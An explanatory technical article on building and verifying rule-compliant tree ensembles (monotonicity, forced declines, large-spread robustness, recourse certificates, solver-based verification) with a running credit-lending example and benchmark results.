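For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's split check was the better choice. It caught 3.5 percentage points more of the spam accounts than the booster-fixer model, with fewer false alarms, and also did better on spam links. Chen and colleagues suggest that a feature schedule like the one above would improve their monotone models. For the lender's income rule, there is no reason to start with the slower booster-fixer method.

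The loop's possible benefit is clearer with the high-confidence rule. A simple way to obey this rule is to leave out all low-cost features, since nobody can then gain by changing them. On spam links, a ten-tree ensemble without those features caught only 79.9% of spam. The booster-fixer model kept them and caught 97.6%, though its false-alarm rate was more than three times that of ordinary XGBoost.

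The rule that Chen and colleagues enforced on Twitter data is narrower than its general form because it covers changes to any one low-cost feature, but not to several at once. The redundancy rule extends this to all the features in one group, such as the total and daily numbers of tweets. Neither guarantee covers a spammer who changes features in two groups at once. The lender would have to cover changes to income and debt ratio together, because an applicant who misstates one can easily misstate the other.

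Some models also satisfied rules they had not been trained to satisfy. On both Twitter datasets, the high-confidence models were also stable. The high-confidence constraint lets a score fall by less than 3.89 when a low-cost feature changes. Because the two inputs can be swapped, it limits rises to the same amount, and the stability rule allowed changes of up to 8.

Tightening the stability limit from 8 to 2 made the model slightly less accurate. The share of spam accounts it caught fell from 86.0% to 83.3%, and the share of other accounts it wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

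### Why adversarial training was not enough

Chen and colleagues used DL2, a 2019 method that turns a logical rule into a penalty, to train neural networks on local versions of their rules. To find violations, DL2 starts near a training example and repeatedly takes gradient steps that change the input to make the violation worse. The trainer then adjusts the network to reduce the violations found. This resembles the booster-fixer loop, but uses a gradient search instead of a solver.

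After training, stronger attacks found violations of the global rules in most of the networks. Where an attack found none, the result table marks the rule as unknown. For example, no attack broke the rule for the network trained for stability on spam accounts, but nobody proved that the rule held. A gradient attack can miss a violation that exists, whereas a solver that exhausts all combinations would find it.

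### The cost of the search

Training took a median of 25 minutes for mining websites, 29 hours for spam accounts and 3 days for spam links. Training XGBoost without rules took about a minute. Most of the extra time was spent in the solver, even though the models were small, with four trees of depth 4 or at most ten of depth 5. Chen and colleagues did not train anything near the size of the earthquake model that Kumar verified, which had 100 trees.

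Several shortcuts keep the solver's task manageable. The solver starts with a limit of 30 seconds, which grows exponentially if it neither finds a violation nor proves that there is none. For monotonicity and stability, the fixer can check only the newest tree and leave the others unchanged. This works for stability because the limits add up. If the outputs of ten trees can each change by at most 0.8, the ensemble's output can change by at most 8.

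One way to obey the high-confidence rule without a solver uses the same addition. Six trees use only features that are hard to change, and four trees use all features but keep their leaf values between −0.45 and 0.45. Changing the low-cost features can then change the output of each of the four trees by at most 0.9, and the total by at most 3.6, so a score of 3.89 or more stays above zero. A user could get this guarantee from any boosting library that clips leaf values, or by scaling down the four trees after training.

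This bound is stricter than necessary because it assumes that one change can take every tree from its highest leaf to its lowest. The solver accounts for which leaves can be reached together, so it can allow larger leaf values. The experiments don't include a clipped baseline, so they don't show how much accuracy the days of solving added. A lender could train the clipped version in minutes and use the loop only if clipping loses too much accuracy.

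Kumar recommends a manual version of the loop. The engineer trains a model without constraints, verifies it, studies the counterexamples, applies a fix and verifies again. The fix may be a monotonicity constraint, a different training setting or an edit to the model. This takes more human work per round but fewer rounds, and the engineer can keep using ordinary training software. The second verification also shows whether the fix was sufficient. In the earthquake example, monotonicity constraints stopped the model from violating one rule, but it still violated the other three.

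### Letting the solver build a whole tree

A solver can also choose the entire tree. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability* (Nanfack, 2022) describes CPTree, a method that writes the learning problem as a constraint program. The user fixes the number of leaves and the maximum depth. Variables record which feature each branch tests at each level, which leaf each training example reaches, and which class each leaf predicts. The solver looks for the values that give the fewest errors on the training data while satisfying every constraint.

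Many requirements for a tree are easy to add to such a program. A hospital can require the tree to check a patient's age before the result of an expensive test, or cap the total cost of the tests on any branch. Nanfack also constrains error rates. On a heart-disease dataset, the unconstrained tree identified 69% of the sick women in the training data. A tree required to identify at least 90% of them identified 94%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84% to 80%. Among sick women in the test set, the share identified rose from 67% to 89%, slightly below 90%, because the constraint applies only to the training data. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 16 sick women in the training set and 9 in the test set, in which case the improvement on new cases would amount to two patients.

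A rule for every input can go into the same program, although Nanfack's examples do not include one. Suppose the lender's data contain a yes-or-no feature for "under 18". For each leaf $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the leaf approves, and let $n_i$ be 1 if the path to it includes the answer "no" to that feature. The constraint

$$a_i \le n_i \quad \text{for every leaf } i$$

allows a leaf to approve only if no minor can reach it. Any tree that the solver returns then obeys the rule by construction, whether or not the data contain minors. If the solver also proves that its tree is optimal, no tree of that size could obey the rule with fewer training errors.

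The difficulty is size. With $N$ examples, $M$ features, $L$ leaves and depth $K$, the number of variables grows as

$$L K (L + M) + N L.$$

For the lender's 1,000 applications, three features and a tree with eight leaves and depth 3, this comes to about 8,300, almost all from the term $NL$. A million applications would need about eight million. The solver's problem here includes the data, whereas Chen and colleagues' solver is given only the clauses. That difference helps explain how they could train on almost 300,000 links.

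Nanfack tested trees of depth 2 to 4 on 20 datasets with 90 to 4,601 examples and gave each run ten minutes. On the largest dataset, the version that chooses its own numerical thresholds found no tree of any depth within that time. Where the solver found trees, their accuracy on new data did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary greedy learner. Running it for three hours did not reliably help, as accuracy on the training data levelled off while accuracy on new data fluctuated and sometimes fell.

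Methods built for speed have since handled more data, but *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) reports that general-purpose solvers still struggle beyond a few thousand examples and depth three. Solving for an ensemble would multiply the structural choices by the number of trees. CPTree therefore suits a lender that wants one small, readable tree and layout constraints that no boosting library offers.

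### Successors for neural networks

Later work has developed training with a solver further for neural networks than for trees. In *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023), the solver chooses each update of the network's last layer, while gradient descent trains the earlier layers. The solver treats the rules as hard constraints and a good fit to the current batch of examples as a soft constraint, so every update obeys the rules.

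*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) presents the closest successor to the booster-fixer loop. Its method also searches for pairs of inputs that break a rule, trains against them and finishes with a proof that none remain. Chen and colleagues had already used logic ensembles in 2021 to enforce a broad class of general rules about several inputs with a full guarantee. The claim in *SMiLE* that no existing method could enforce such rules with a full guarantee may therefore be true only of neural networks.

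Their main addition reduces the computation needed for the search. Two small auxiliary models calculate a lower and an upper bound for the values that the large network passes to its last layer, and the program clips those values to the bounds. The solver then has to examine only the small models and the last layer. If the solver runs out of time before proving the rule, it still reports a limit on the size of any violation.

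Every model in the experiments ended training with a proof that it obeyed its rule. On a task of recognising the handwritten digit zero, the rule limited how much the score could change when every pixel changed slightly. Accuracy was 99.6% without the rule, 98.8% with the rule set for the smallest allowed pixel change, and 95.9% for the largest.

The search takes little compute, but it restricts the large network. The solver treats the clipped values as free to lie anywhere between their bounds, even when it compares an input with itself. If the rule allows scores to differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a model can pass only if its large network moves each score by no more than $\varepsilon$. A monotonicity rule allows no fall, so the small models alone determine the output. A lender could clip the score of a large boosted ensemble between the scores of two small verified ensembles, and would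 face the same restriction.

### A guarantee about a rate, checked after every tree

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) also puts a check inside the training loop, in this case for boosted trees, but it uses no solver and its guarantee is weaker than a rule that holds for every input. It deals with recourse, which is whether a person whom the model rejects could reverse the decision with a feasible and affordable change. A lender might want 70% of declined applicants to be able to win approval through such a change, for example by paying off some debt.

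For every training applicant, the program keeps a box of inputs and a number called the credit. Any feasible change that ends inside the box gives a score of at least the credit. After each new tree, the program picks a side of the tree's first split that the applicant can feasibly reach. It shrinks the box to that side and adds the lowest leaf value still reachable there to the credit. A positive credit proves that the applicant has a feasible way to get approved. The check is sound but incomplete, because an applicant without a positive credit may still have such a way.

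The share of rejected applicants with a positive credit, $\hat V_t$, is therefore known after every tree $t$. If it is below the target $\rho$, the program raises the weight $\gamma$ that training gives to recourse:

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t \, e^{\lambda(\rho - \hat V_t)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment and fixed limits keep $\gamma$ in range. This addresses a weakness of penalties with a fixed weight. Hossain and colleagues prove that such training can jump from a model with almost no recourse to one with far more than requested, with no weight that produces anything in between.

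A final step extends the result from the training applicants to new ones. The lender trains several models and tests them on people kept out of training. It accepts a model only if the lower confidence bound on the share of rejected people with recourse, meaning a way to reverse the rejection, reaches the target. In simulations with additive costs, this procedure guaranteed recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 of 12 for RABIT, an earlier method with a fixed weight. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and only while new applicants come from the same population. An individual applicant may still have no recourse.

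## Checking the finished ensemble, and training it so that the check is feasible

A lender that bought its model or has already put it into use cannot build its rule into training, so it needs post-hoc verification. An ensemble consists of finitely many comparisons and additions, so the lender can write the ensemble as a formula and give the formula and the rule to a solver.

### Turning trees into a formula

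Kumar writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression. A leaf becomes the number it holds. A node that compares feature $x_j$ with a threshold $\theta$ becomes

$$\text{If}(x_j < \theta,\ \text{left subtree},\ \text{right subtree}),$$

and each subtree expands in the same way. The model's score is the base score plus the sum of these expressions. For a model with 100 trees of depth 5, Kumar's sum contains 2,380 leaf values.

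The solver receives this sum along with the negation of the rule. For the rule about minors, the negation is that some applicant is under 18 and scores above zero. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the model obeys the rule on every input within the stated ranges. Formulas of this kind contain only comparisons and sums. Given enough time and memory, the solver always either finds a solution or proves that none exists, so the check is sound and complete.

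Suppose the lender's model has a base score of 0.2 and two trees:

$$h_1 = \text{If}(\text{income} < 30{,}000,\ -0.6,\ \text{If}(\text{debt ratio} < 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.1))$$

$$h_2 = \text{If}(\text{age} < 25,\ \text{If}(\text{income} < 30{,}000,\ 0.3,\ -0.6),\ 0.2)$$

The solver has to find an applicant with age < 18 and $0.2 + h_1 + h_2 > 0$. Anyone under 18 is also under 25, so the last leaf of the second tree is out of reach. That leaves six pairs of leaves, three of which would need an income both below and above 30,000. The other three are possible:

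| Minor's income and debt ratio | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum of trees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income < 30,000 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| income ≥ 30,000, debt ratio < 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| income ≥ 30,000, debt ratio ≥ 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The middle row has a positive score, so the solver returns a counterexample such as a 17-year-old with an income of 45,000 and a debt ratio of 0.2.

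If the lender forgets the base score, all three totals are negative and the solver appears to prove a rule that the model breaks. This mistake is easy to make with XGBoost because the library stores the base score separately from the exported trees. Rounding can cause a similar error, because XGBoost calculates with 32-bit numbers while the solver's arithmetic is exact. Kumar therefore converted thresholds, leaf values and inputs to 32-bit values first, and confirmed every counterexample by running it through the original model.

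A proof cannot be checked by running the ensemble on a single input. The lender can protect itself against rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger claim than it needs, for example that no minor scores above −0.001. That margin is larger than the rounding error from adding a hundred leaf values between −1 and 1.

The same formula helps to diagnose a counterexample. Kumar fixes all the features at the counterexample's values, frees one, and asks the solver whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the feature stays free, and the procedure moves on to the next. For the 17-year-old, freeing income or debt ratio can change the approval, but freeing age can't. The approval therefore depends only on income and debt ratio, and the model ignores this applicant's age even though the rule is about age.

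Kumar also compared the solver with brute force on the rule about distant sites with weak shaking. A grid with 200 values per feature produced 1.6 billion inputs, 32.6 million of them in the region the rule covers. The grid search ran for 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie in a strip 5 metres wide, and neighbouring grid points are about 16 metres apart.

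### One tree at a time, or all at once

Silas's Model Audit gives the solver one tree at a time, so the solver doesn't have to consider combinations of leaves from different trees. If every tree obeys a region rule, a two-class voting forest made of those trees does too, by the same theorem that justifies forced leaves. The check needs one query per tree, and the queries can run in parallel. Bride and colleagues timed it on forests trained on 72,983 used-car sales. The time grew linearly with the number of trees and exponentially with their depth. Checking 1,000 trees with a depth limit of 32 took under 20 minutes.

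This check is sound but incomplete, as the forest with the three income bands showed. The two-tree model with a base score of zero would also fail it, because each tree gives some minors a positive number, even though the table shows that every minor's total is below zero.

Ordinary forests will probably fail the tree-by-tree check often, because every tree must decline the applicant in every leaf that a minor can reach, and ordinary training doesn't push trees towards that. The check is therefore most useful for confirming that a model trained to obey a rule does obey it. If another model fails, the lender still doesn't know whether the ensemble breaks the rule.

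Checking the whole ensemble shows whether it obeys the rule, but can take far longer. With $B$ trees of depth $d$, there are up to $2^{dB}$ combinations of leaves. According to Bride and colleagues, an earlier method by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had to consider all of them and in practice handled 25 trees of depth 20, for which the maximum is $2^{500}$. Kumar's 100 trees of depth 5 have the same maximum, yet the solver checked each region rule in under a second. The solver can discard many combinations at once, as the condition on age did in the example.

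Those fast answers were all counterexamples, however, and the solver needs only one combination that works to find a counterexample, while a proof has to exclude every combination. The study's only such proof for a whole XGBoost ensemble, the one for monotonicity, took 480 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds tree by tree. That formula was also twice as large, because the rule compares two inputs. Run times also depend on the type of model. One query on an explainable boosting machine, which adds up lookup tables for single features and pairs of features, took 1,331 seconds even though the answer was a counterexample.

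A lender can run the fast check first and accept the model if it passes. If the model fails, the whole-ensemble check can still prove that it obeys the rule or produce a real counterexample.

### Why the general problem is hard

Much of the theory concerns local robustness at one input, against any change within a given budget. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved this problem NP-complete for tree ensembles in 2016, and that later work largely extended the result to trees with a single split. Running the model on a proposed attack quickly shows whether it works, but no known method can always find an attack or rule one out in polynomial time. Such a method would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

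A short argument, which is not from those papers, shows where the difficulty comes from. In the logic problem 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, the task is to make a set of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" all true at once. Each variable can be represented by a feature between 0 and 1 that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause by a tree of depth 3 that outputs 0 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. With a base score of 0.5, the ensemble's score is positive exactly when every clause is true.

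All features start at 0, and the attacker can raise each by up to 1. If the starting input's score is negative, an attack that makes the score positive solves the puzzle. Each tree is trivial to attack alone, but attacking them together is hard because a change that works on one tree can undo the attack on another.

### Spreading the thresholds apart

Calzavara and colleagues remove this interference by restricting the model. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most $k$. They call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart. Thresholds within one tree can be closer. The attacker can move a value $x$ anywhere between $x-k$ and $x+k$, an interval too short to contain thresholds from two trees. At any given input, the attacker's change to a feature can therefore affect the output of at most one tree.

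Suppose applicants can misstate their income by up to 500, and two trees split on income at 30,000 and 30,400. An applicant who earns 30,200 can report an income below the first threshold or above the second, but not both. If the second threshold moves to 31,200, no applicant can reach both thresholds, so attacks on the two trees never need opposite changes to income.

Since attacks on different trees now change different features, an attacker can carry them out together if the budget allows. For a hard-voting forest with an odd number $m$ of trees, this gives a simple check at one input:

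1. For each tree, find the smallest change that moves the input to a leaf with the wrong class.
2. Take the $(m+1)/2$ trees that need the smallest changes. They are enough for a majority.
3. Combine those changes and compare the total with the budget.

Suppose an ensemble has three trees, the smallest changes that flip their votes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in standardised units, and the attacker has a budget of 0.45. The attacker has to flip two votes. If the budget applies to each feature separately, the attack succeeds because the two smallest changes, 0.3 and 0.4, are both within it. If the budget limits the sum of all changes, the attack fails because it needs 0.7. For an ensemble with $N$ nodes and $m$ trees, the running time of the check grows as $N + m \log m$.

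Boosted ensembles are harder to check because each tree contributes a number instead of a vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the check takes linear time if the attacker can change every feature by up to $k$. The program picks the most harmful leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the effects. If one limit covers the changes to all features together, the attacker must choose which trees to attack, and the problem is NP-hard again, even though the trees do not interfere.

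Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6. Each number has its own tree and its own feature, and the tree adds the number to the score when the feature exceeds that number. All features start at 0.25. The target is both the score at which the prediction changes and the limit on the attacker's total change to the features. With a target of 8, the attacker can raise the first two features past 3 and 5, which takes a total change of just over 7.5 and adds 8 to the score. With a target of 7, no attack works, because raising both of those features exceeds the limit and raising only the third adds just 6 to the score. An attack can succeed exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

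| What the attacker may change | Ordinary ensemble | Large-spread, hard voting | Large-spread, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| every feature by up to $k$ | NP-hard | polynomial | linear |
| all features by a total of $k$ | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard |
| up to $k$ features by any amount | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard |

Hard voting stays easy to check in every row because each tree counts for one vote, so the attacker's best target is always the majority of trees that needs the least budget to change. For the NP-hard boosted cases, Calzavara and colleagues give an algorithm that tabulates the most damage possible with each amount of budget. It is fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as three features. However, under the definition, protecting against arbitrary changes to a feature requires that no two trees use the same feature.

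### Training large-spread ensembles

The 2023 method starts with an ordinary random forest that has several times as many trees as the final model needs. It picks one tree at random, then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features. Selection alone was not enough, because any two trees in the ordinary forests conflicted, so the method also pushes apart thresholds that are too close, by random amounts, until no conflict remains. If it can't resolve the conflicts within a set number of rounds, it discards the new tree. For large forests, the user can also divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the forest on each.

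The 2024 method for boosted trees is simpler. It changes LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use another threshold on that feature within $2k$ of it. The program may eventually run out of permitted thresholds and stop adding trees.

In the 2023 experiments, the loss in performance from this training depended strongly on the dataset. These are the results for forests of 101 trees at the largest attack budget tested, which was 0.0006 for spam and 0.015 for the others. "Robust" is the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no attack within the budget can cause it to misclassify.

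| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Malware | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The ranges appear where SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests (unrelated to Silas), ran out of time on some inputs. On malware, the ordinary forest relied on a few numerical features that the large-spread forest used less. On web spam, the large-spread forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of robustness, and a similar result would be a poor trade-off for the lender.

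Boosting reduced the loss of accuracy. When the attacker could change every feature slightly, the large-spread boosted models matched ordinary LightGBM's accuracy on all three datasets, at 97% for clothing and 99% for digits and spam. Against the other attackers, they lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that later trees compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones. Robustness usually rose too, but it fell from 72% to 66% on clothing images with the largest total budget.

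The checks were much faster. Verifying the 2023 digit forest on the whole test set took 129 seconds. SILVA, with a limit of two minutes per image, took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 168 images undecided. Almost all of those were still undecided after ten minutes each. For boosted models of equal size, checking 500 clothing images at the largest per-feature budget took 4 seconds instead of 3,448. SILVA was faster in one digit experiment, at 1 second against 13, so some ordinary ensembles are easy to verify.

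These datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which give the trees many possible splits. The lender has only three features. If its rule allows for an error of one year in age, thresholds in different trees must be more than two years apart, so only about 30 trees could split on ages between 18 and 80. A lender with so few features should expect a larger loss of accuracy or a smaller ensemble.

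### Certificates cover one input at a time

A large-spread ensemble's robustness at a given input is quick to check, but the large spread doesn't make the model robust there. The digit forest classifies 99% of test images correctly and is robust on 94%, so an attacker can still change the answer on about 5%. The 2024 paper by Calzavara and colleagues calls this property local robustness and leaves rules that cover all inputs to future work.

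Spreading the thresholds does not make region rules easy to verify either. To show this, the logic puzzle can be adapted so that the thresholds for "$a$ is true" lie at different points between 0.6 and 0.9, and those for "$a$ is false" between 0.1 and 0.4. No value of the feature satisfies both kinds, and for a small enough $k$ the ensemble is large-spread. But finding an input with a positive score anywhere in the full range still solves the puzzle. The spread restricts an attacker with a small budget, but a region rule covers every input in the region.

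CERBO, the November 2026 method for training boosted trees with recourse, also provides certificates for individual people. A robustness certificate shows that no change within the set limit would reverse the person's decision, while a recourse certificate shows that at least one would. Hossain and colleagues show that their certifier also works on finished models from other libraries, including XGBoost and LightGBM.

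Suppose the two-tree model declines a 40-year-old with an income of 28,000 and a debt ratio of 0.3, whose score is −0.2. The applicant could raise their income by up to 3,000 or reduce their debt. The certifier starts from the base score of 0.2 and goes through the trees in order. In the first tree, it chooses the side with incomes of at least 30,000. The applicant's debt ratio will not rise above 0.4, so the lowest value they can reach on that side is 0.5, which brings the guaranteed score to 0.7. The second tree adds 0.2 for anyone aged 25 or over. The total of 0.9 proves that raising income to 30,000 would get the applicant approved, and the certifier finds it without searching over combinations.

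The certifier can miss such changes because it chooses one side of each tree's first split and does not go back to try the other. On XGBoost and LightGBM models, it took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person and found certificates for 0.1% to 23% of rejected people, depending on the dataset and budget. A heuristic search took 41.6 milliseconds and found valid changes for 9% to 73%.

Training with the certificates makes them more common. In a test of CERBO's models on four datasets, an exact solver found that 79% of rejected people had an achievable way to get approved. The search found such a way for 77% of rejected people, and the certifier found one for 57%. The remaining 21% had none, even though the models were trained to provide recourse.

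### Measuring how much of the input space breaks a rule

A single counterexample doesn't show whether the violation covers a narrow strip or half the region. The lender can get a rough idea of the extent by tightening the rule and running the solver again. Kumar did this for groundwater depth, and the model broke the rule at every limit from 3 to 6 metres. Two recent methods measure it directly.

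Zhao and colleagues measure what share of a model's confidently classified inputs is fair, meaning that no change covered by their fairness rule alters the class. Their program, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain violations, then calculates the affected volume. Because the number of boxes can be very large, the program reports a lower and an upper bound that hold whenever the user stops it.

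Let $V$ be the volume of the whole input space and $L$ the volume of the low-confidence boxes found so far. Let $C$ be the volume of the confident boxes already examined, and $U$ the unfair part of it. The fair share of confident inputs then satisfies

$$\frac{C-U}{V-L} \;\le\; \text{fair share} \;\le\; \frac{V-L-U}{V-L}.$$

With $V = 100$, $L = 20$, $C = 50$ and $U = 5$, the share lies between 56% and 94%. The gap comes from the 30 units that the program has not yet examined. BoxQTE examines the largest boxes first because they narrow the gap fastest. Zhao and colleagues tested it on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, which are much smaller than many models in use.

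*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts regions instead of measuring volume. The ensemble's thresholds together divide the input space into regions, and the program, XCount, counts those in which changing only an input's sensitive features can move its score by more than a chosen amount. XCount splits the problem into overlapping parts, estimates the size of their union, and guarantees with a stated probability that the total is within a stated error. On 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, it ran about ten times faster than general counting programs. Regularisation, which penalises complex models during training, lowered the count.

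Both kinds of measurement are easy to misread, as the rule about minors shows. In the two-tree model, the violation covers incomes of at least 30,000 with debt ratios below 0.4. If debt ratios run from 0 to 1 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, the violation fills 28% of the space of minors. If the form accepts incomes up to 10 million, the figure is 40% for the same model. Counting cells gives 25%. None of these figures is the share of real underage applicants who would get a loan, which depends on who applies. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a model over the same ranges, or for finding where violations are concentrated. For cell counts, the two versions should also have the same thresholds, because a model with more thresholds has more cells.

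### Repair by moving the decision threshold

If verification finds a violation, the lender may be able to fix it by raising the approval threshold, without changing any tree. Let $M$ be the highest score in a region where the model must decline. If the lender approves only applicants who score above $M$, the model obeys the rule. A solver can find $M$ by repeatedly checking whether any score in the region exceeds a trial value.

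In the two-tree model, the highest score for a minor is 0.1, so raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes the model obey the rule. It also declines everyone aged 18 to 24, because the trees do not distinguish them from minors. Decisions for older applicants stay the same. A guard or a cap in the forbidden region would not change decisions for young adults, so raising the threshold makes sense mainly when the lender cannot add code, for example because a vendor's product lets it adjust only the threshold.

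An upper bound on $M$ would also guarantee the rule, and adding up each tree's highest reachable leaf gives one without a solver. Here that bound is $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0$. But the two leaves require different incomes, so no minor scores that high. The highest score the model gives anyone is 0.9, so a model repaired with this bound would decline everyone.

A single threshold $\tau$ can enforce forced declines in a region $R_D$ and forced approvals in a region $R_A$ only if

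$$\max_{x \in R_D} f(x) \;\le\; \tau \;<\; \min_{x \in R_A} f(x).$$

The method can't fix violations of a monotonicity rule about scores, since it leaves every score unchanged. It can increase recourse, because a lower threshold makes approval easier, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. Hossain and colleagues tried eleven threshold shifts on ordinary boosted models and on models from RABIT, the earlier recourse method. CERBO without any shift still had a better trade-off between accuracy and recourse in 11 of 12 settings.

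### What each approach requires, proves and reveals

| Approach | Requires | Proves | Reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction: forced leaves or monotone splits | control of training, and a rule that survives combining the trees | the rule holds for every input | nothing about where an unconstrained model would fail |
| Construction with a solver in the training loop | the same control, a rule the trainer can handle, and often hours or days | the rule holds for every input | counterexamples to earlier versions of the model |
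| Verification tree by tree | the finished trees, and a proof that the rule survives combining them | the rule holds for every input, if all trees pass | which trees break the rule, but not whether the ensemble does |
| Verification of the whole ensemble | the trees, the base score and possibly a long run | the rule holds for every input, if no solution exists | a counterexample, if one exists |
| Large-spread training and its check | special training and a fixed attack budget | the decision is stable at the input checked | inputs where an attack succeeds |
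| Recourse certificate | a list of feasible changes and their costs | one person has a way to get approved | the change that person can make |
| Measurement of violations | a range for every feature, or a division into cells | bounds on the extent, or an estimate with a stated chance of error | how widespread the violations are |

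## What rules cost in accuracy and what they leave unfixed

Making a model obey a rule changes some of its predictions, which can raise or lower its accuracy. For a region rule, the lender can calculate the change in accuracy from three numbers. For monotonicity, it has to train one model with the rule and one without, then compare their accuracy.

### Calculating the cost of a region rule

Suppose the lender puts a guard or a cap on a finished model, so that predictions outside the region stay the same. Let $q$ be the share of cases in the region. Let $a$ be how often the free model, the one without the rule, is right there, and $b$ how often the forced class is right there. Accuracy then changes by

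$$\Delta = q\,(b - a).$$

For example, a region might contain 2% of all applicants, with the free model right on 90% of them. If the forced class is right 97% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.02 × 0.07, or 0.14 percentage points, which is 14 more correct decisions per 10,000 test applicants. If the forced class is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls by 0.6 points, which is 60 fewer correct decisions. The loss cannot exceed $q$, the region's share of applicants, so a rule about 2% of applicants lowers accuracy by at most two points.

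With two classes, the formula has a second form. Let $d$ be the share of cases in the region to which the free model gives the forbidden class, and let $p$ be how often the forced class is right for those cases. The rule overturns only these predictions, so

$$\Delta = q\,d\,(2p - 1).$$

A region rule therefore raises accuracy exactly when the forced class is right in more than half of the predictions it overturns.

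In the lender's files, all 50 minors had low incomes, and the three-leaf tree already declined everyone with a low income. The rule about minors therefore changes none of the tree's decisions on these files and doesn't lower its measured accuracy, even though it stops the tree from approving a 17-year-old who earns 45,000. If the files contained no minors, $q$ would be zero and no rule about minors would lower measured accuracy, not even a rule to approve them all.

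Clerks approved ten of the 50 minors by mistake, so a test that uses their decisions as labels counts ten correct rejections as errors. The lender should correct such labels before measuring accuracy.

The formula doesn't apply if the lender retrains the trees or raises the approval threshold, because both can change decisions outside the region.

### What monotonicity cost on credit data

A monotonicity rule can change predictions anywhere, so any loss of accuracy has to be measured by experiment. The broadest such experiment for credit is Koklev's December 2025 benchmark, which covers five public datasets and three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). For each combination, Koklev trained an unconstrained model and a constrained one on the same training cases and compared them on the same test cases. The models predict default, so a high score means the borrower is predicted to be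 a higher risk.

The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev expressed the cost of the rules as a percentage of the free model's AUC:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}}} \times 100\%.$$

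A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Each range in the table covers the results from the three libraries, and a negative value means performance improved. The last column shows the result of reversing every direction, which Koklev tried only with XGBoost.

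| Dataset | Training cases | Features with a rule | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 21.2% |
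| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% | 9.7% |

The rules reduced AUC by 0.2% or less on the two largest datasets. The largest reduction was 2.9%, for LightGBM on the Polish companies dataset. That percentage slightly understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, a 2.9% drop from an AUC of 0.900 would leave 0.874, which is a loss of 6.5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

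AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, but a lender that sets interest rates from those probabilities would then charge too little. Such a lender needs calibrated predictions, meaning that about 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default. The Brier score rises when calibration worsens or when the model separates safe from risky borrowers less sharply, so the 13% increase on the Polish data could come from either.

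Only 4.7% of companies in that dataset went bankrupt, and AUC can be high even when a model does poorly on rare cases. Koklev therefore also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged companies really fail. The rules lowered that area by 14% to 16%, a loss that a bank using the model to pick companies for review would probably notice.

Koklev suggests that the Polish rules were costly because there were many of them relative to the amount of data. The German dataset speaks against this as a full explanation. It has 5.7 rules per 1,000 training cases, against 5.6 for the Polish one, and an average AUC cost of only 0.3%. (With 300 test cases, that average is uncertain by a point or two.)

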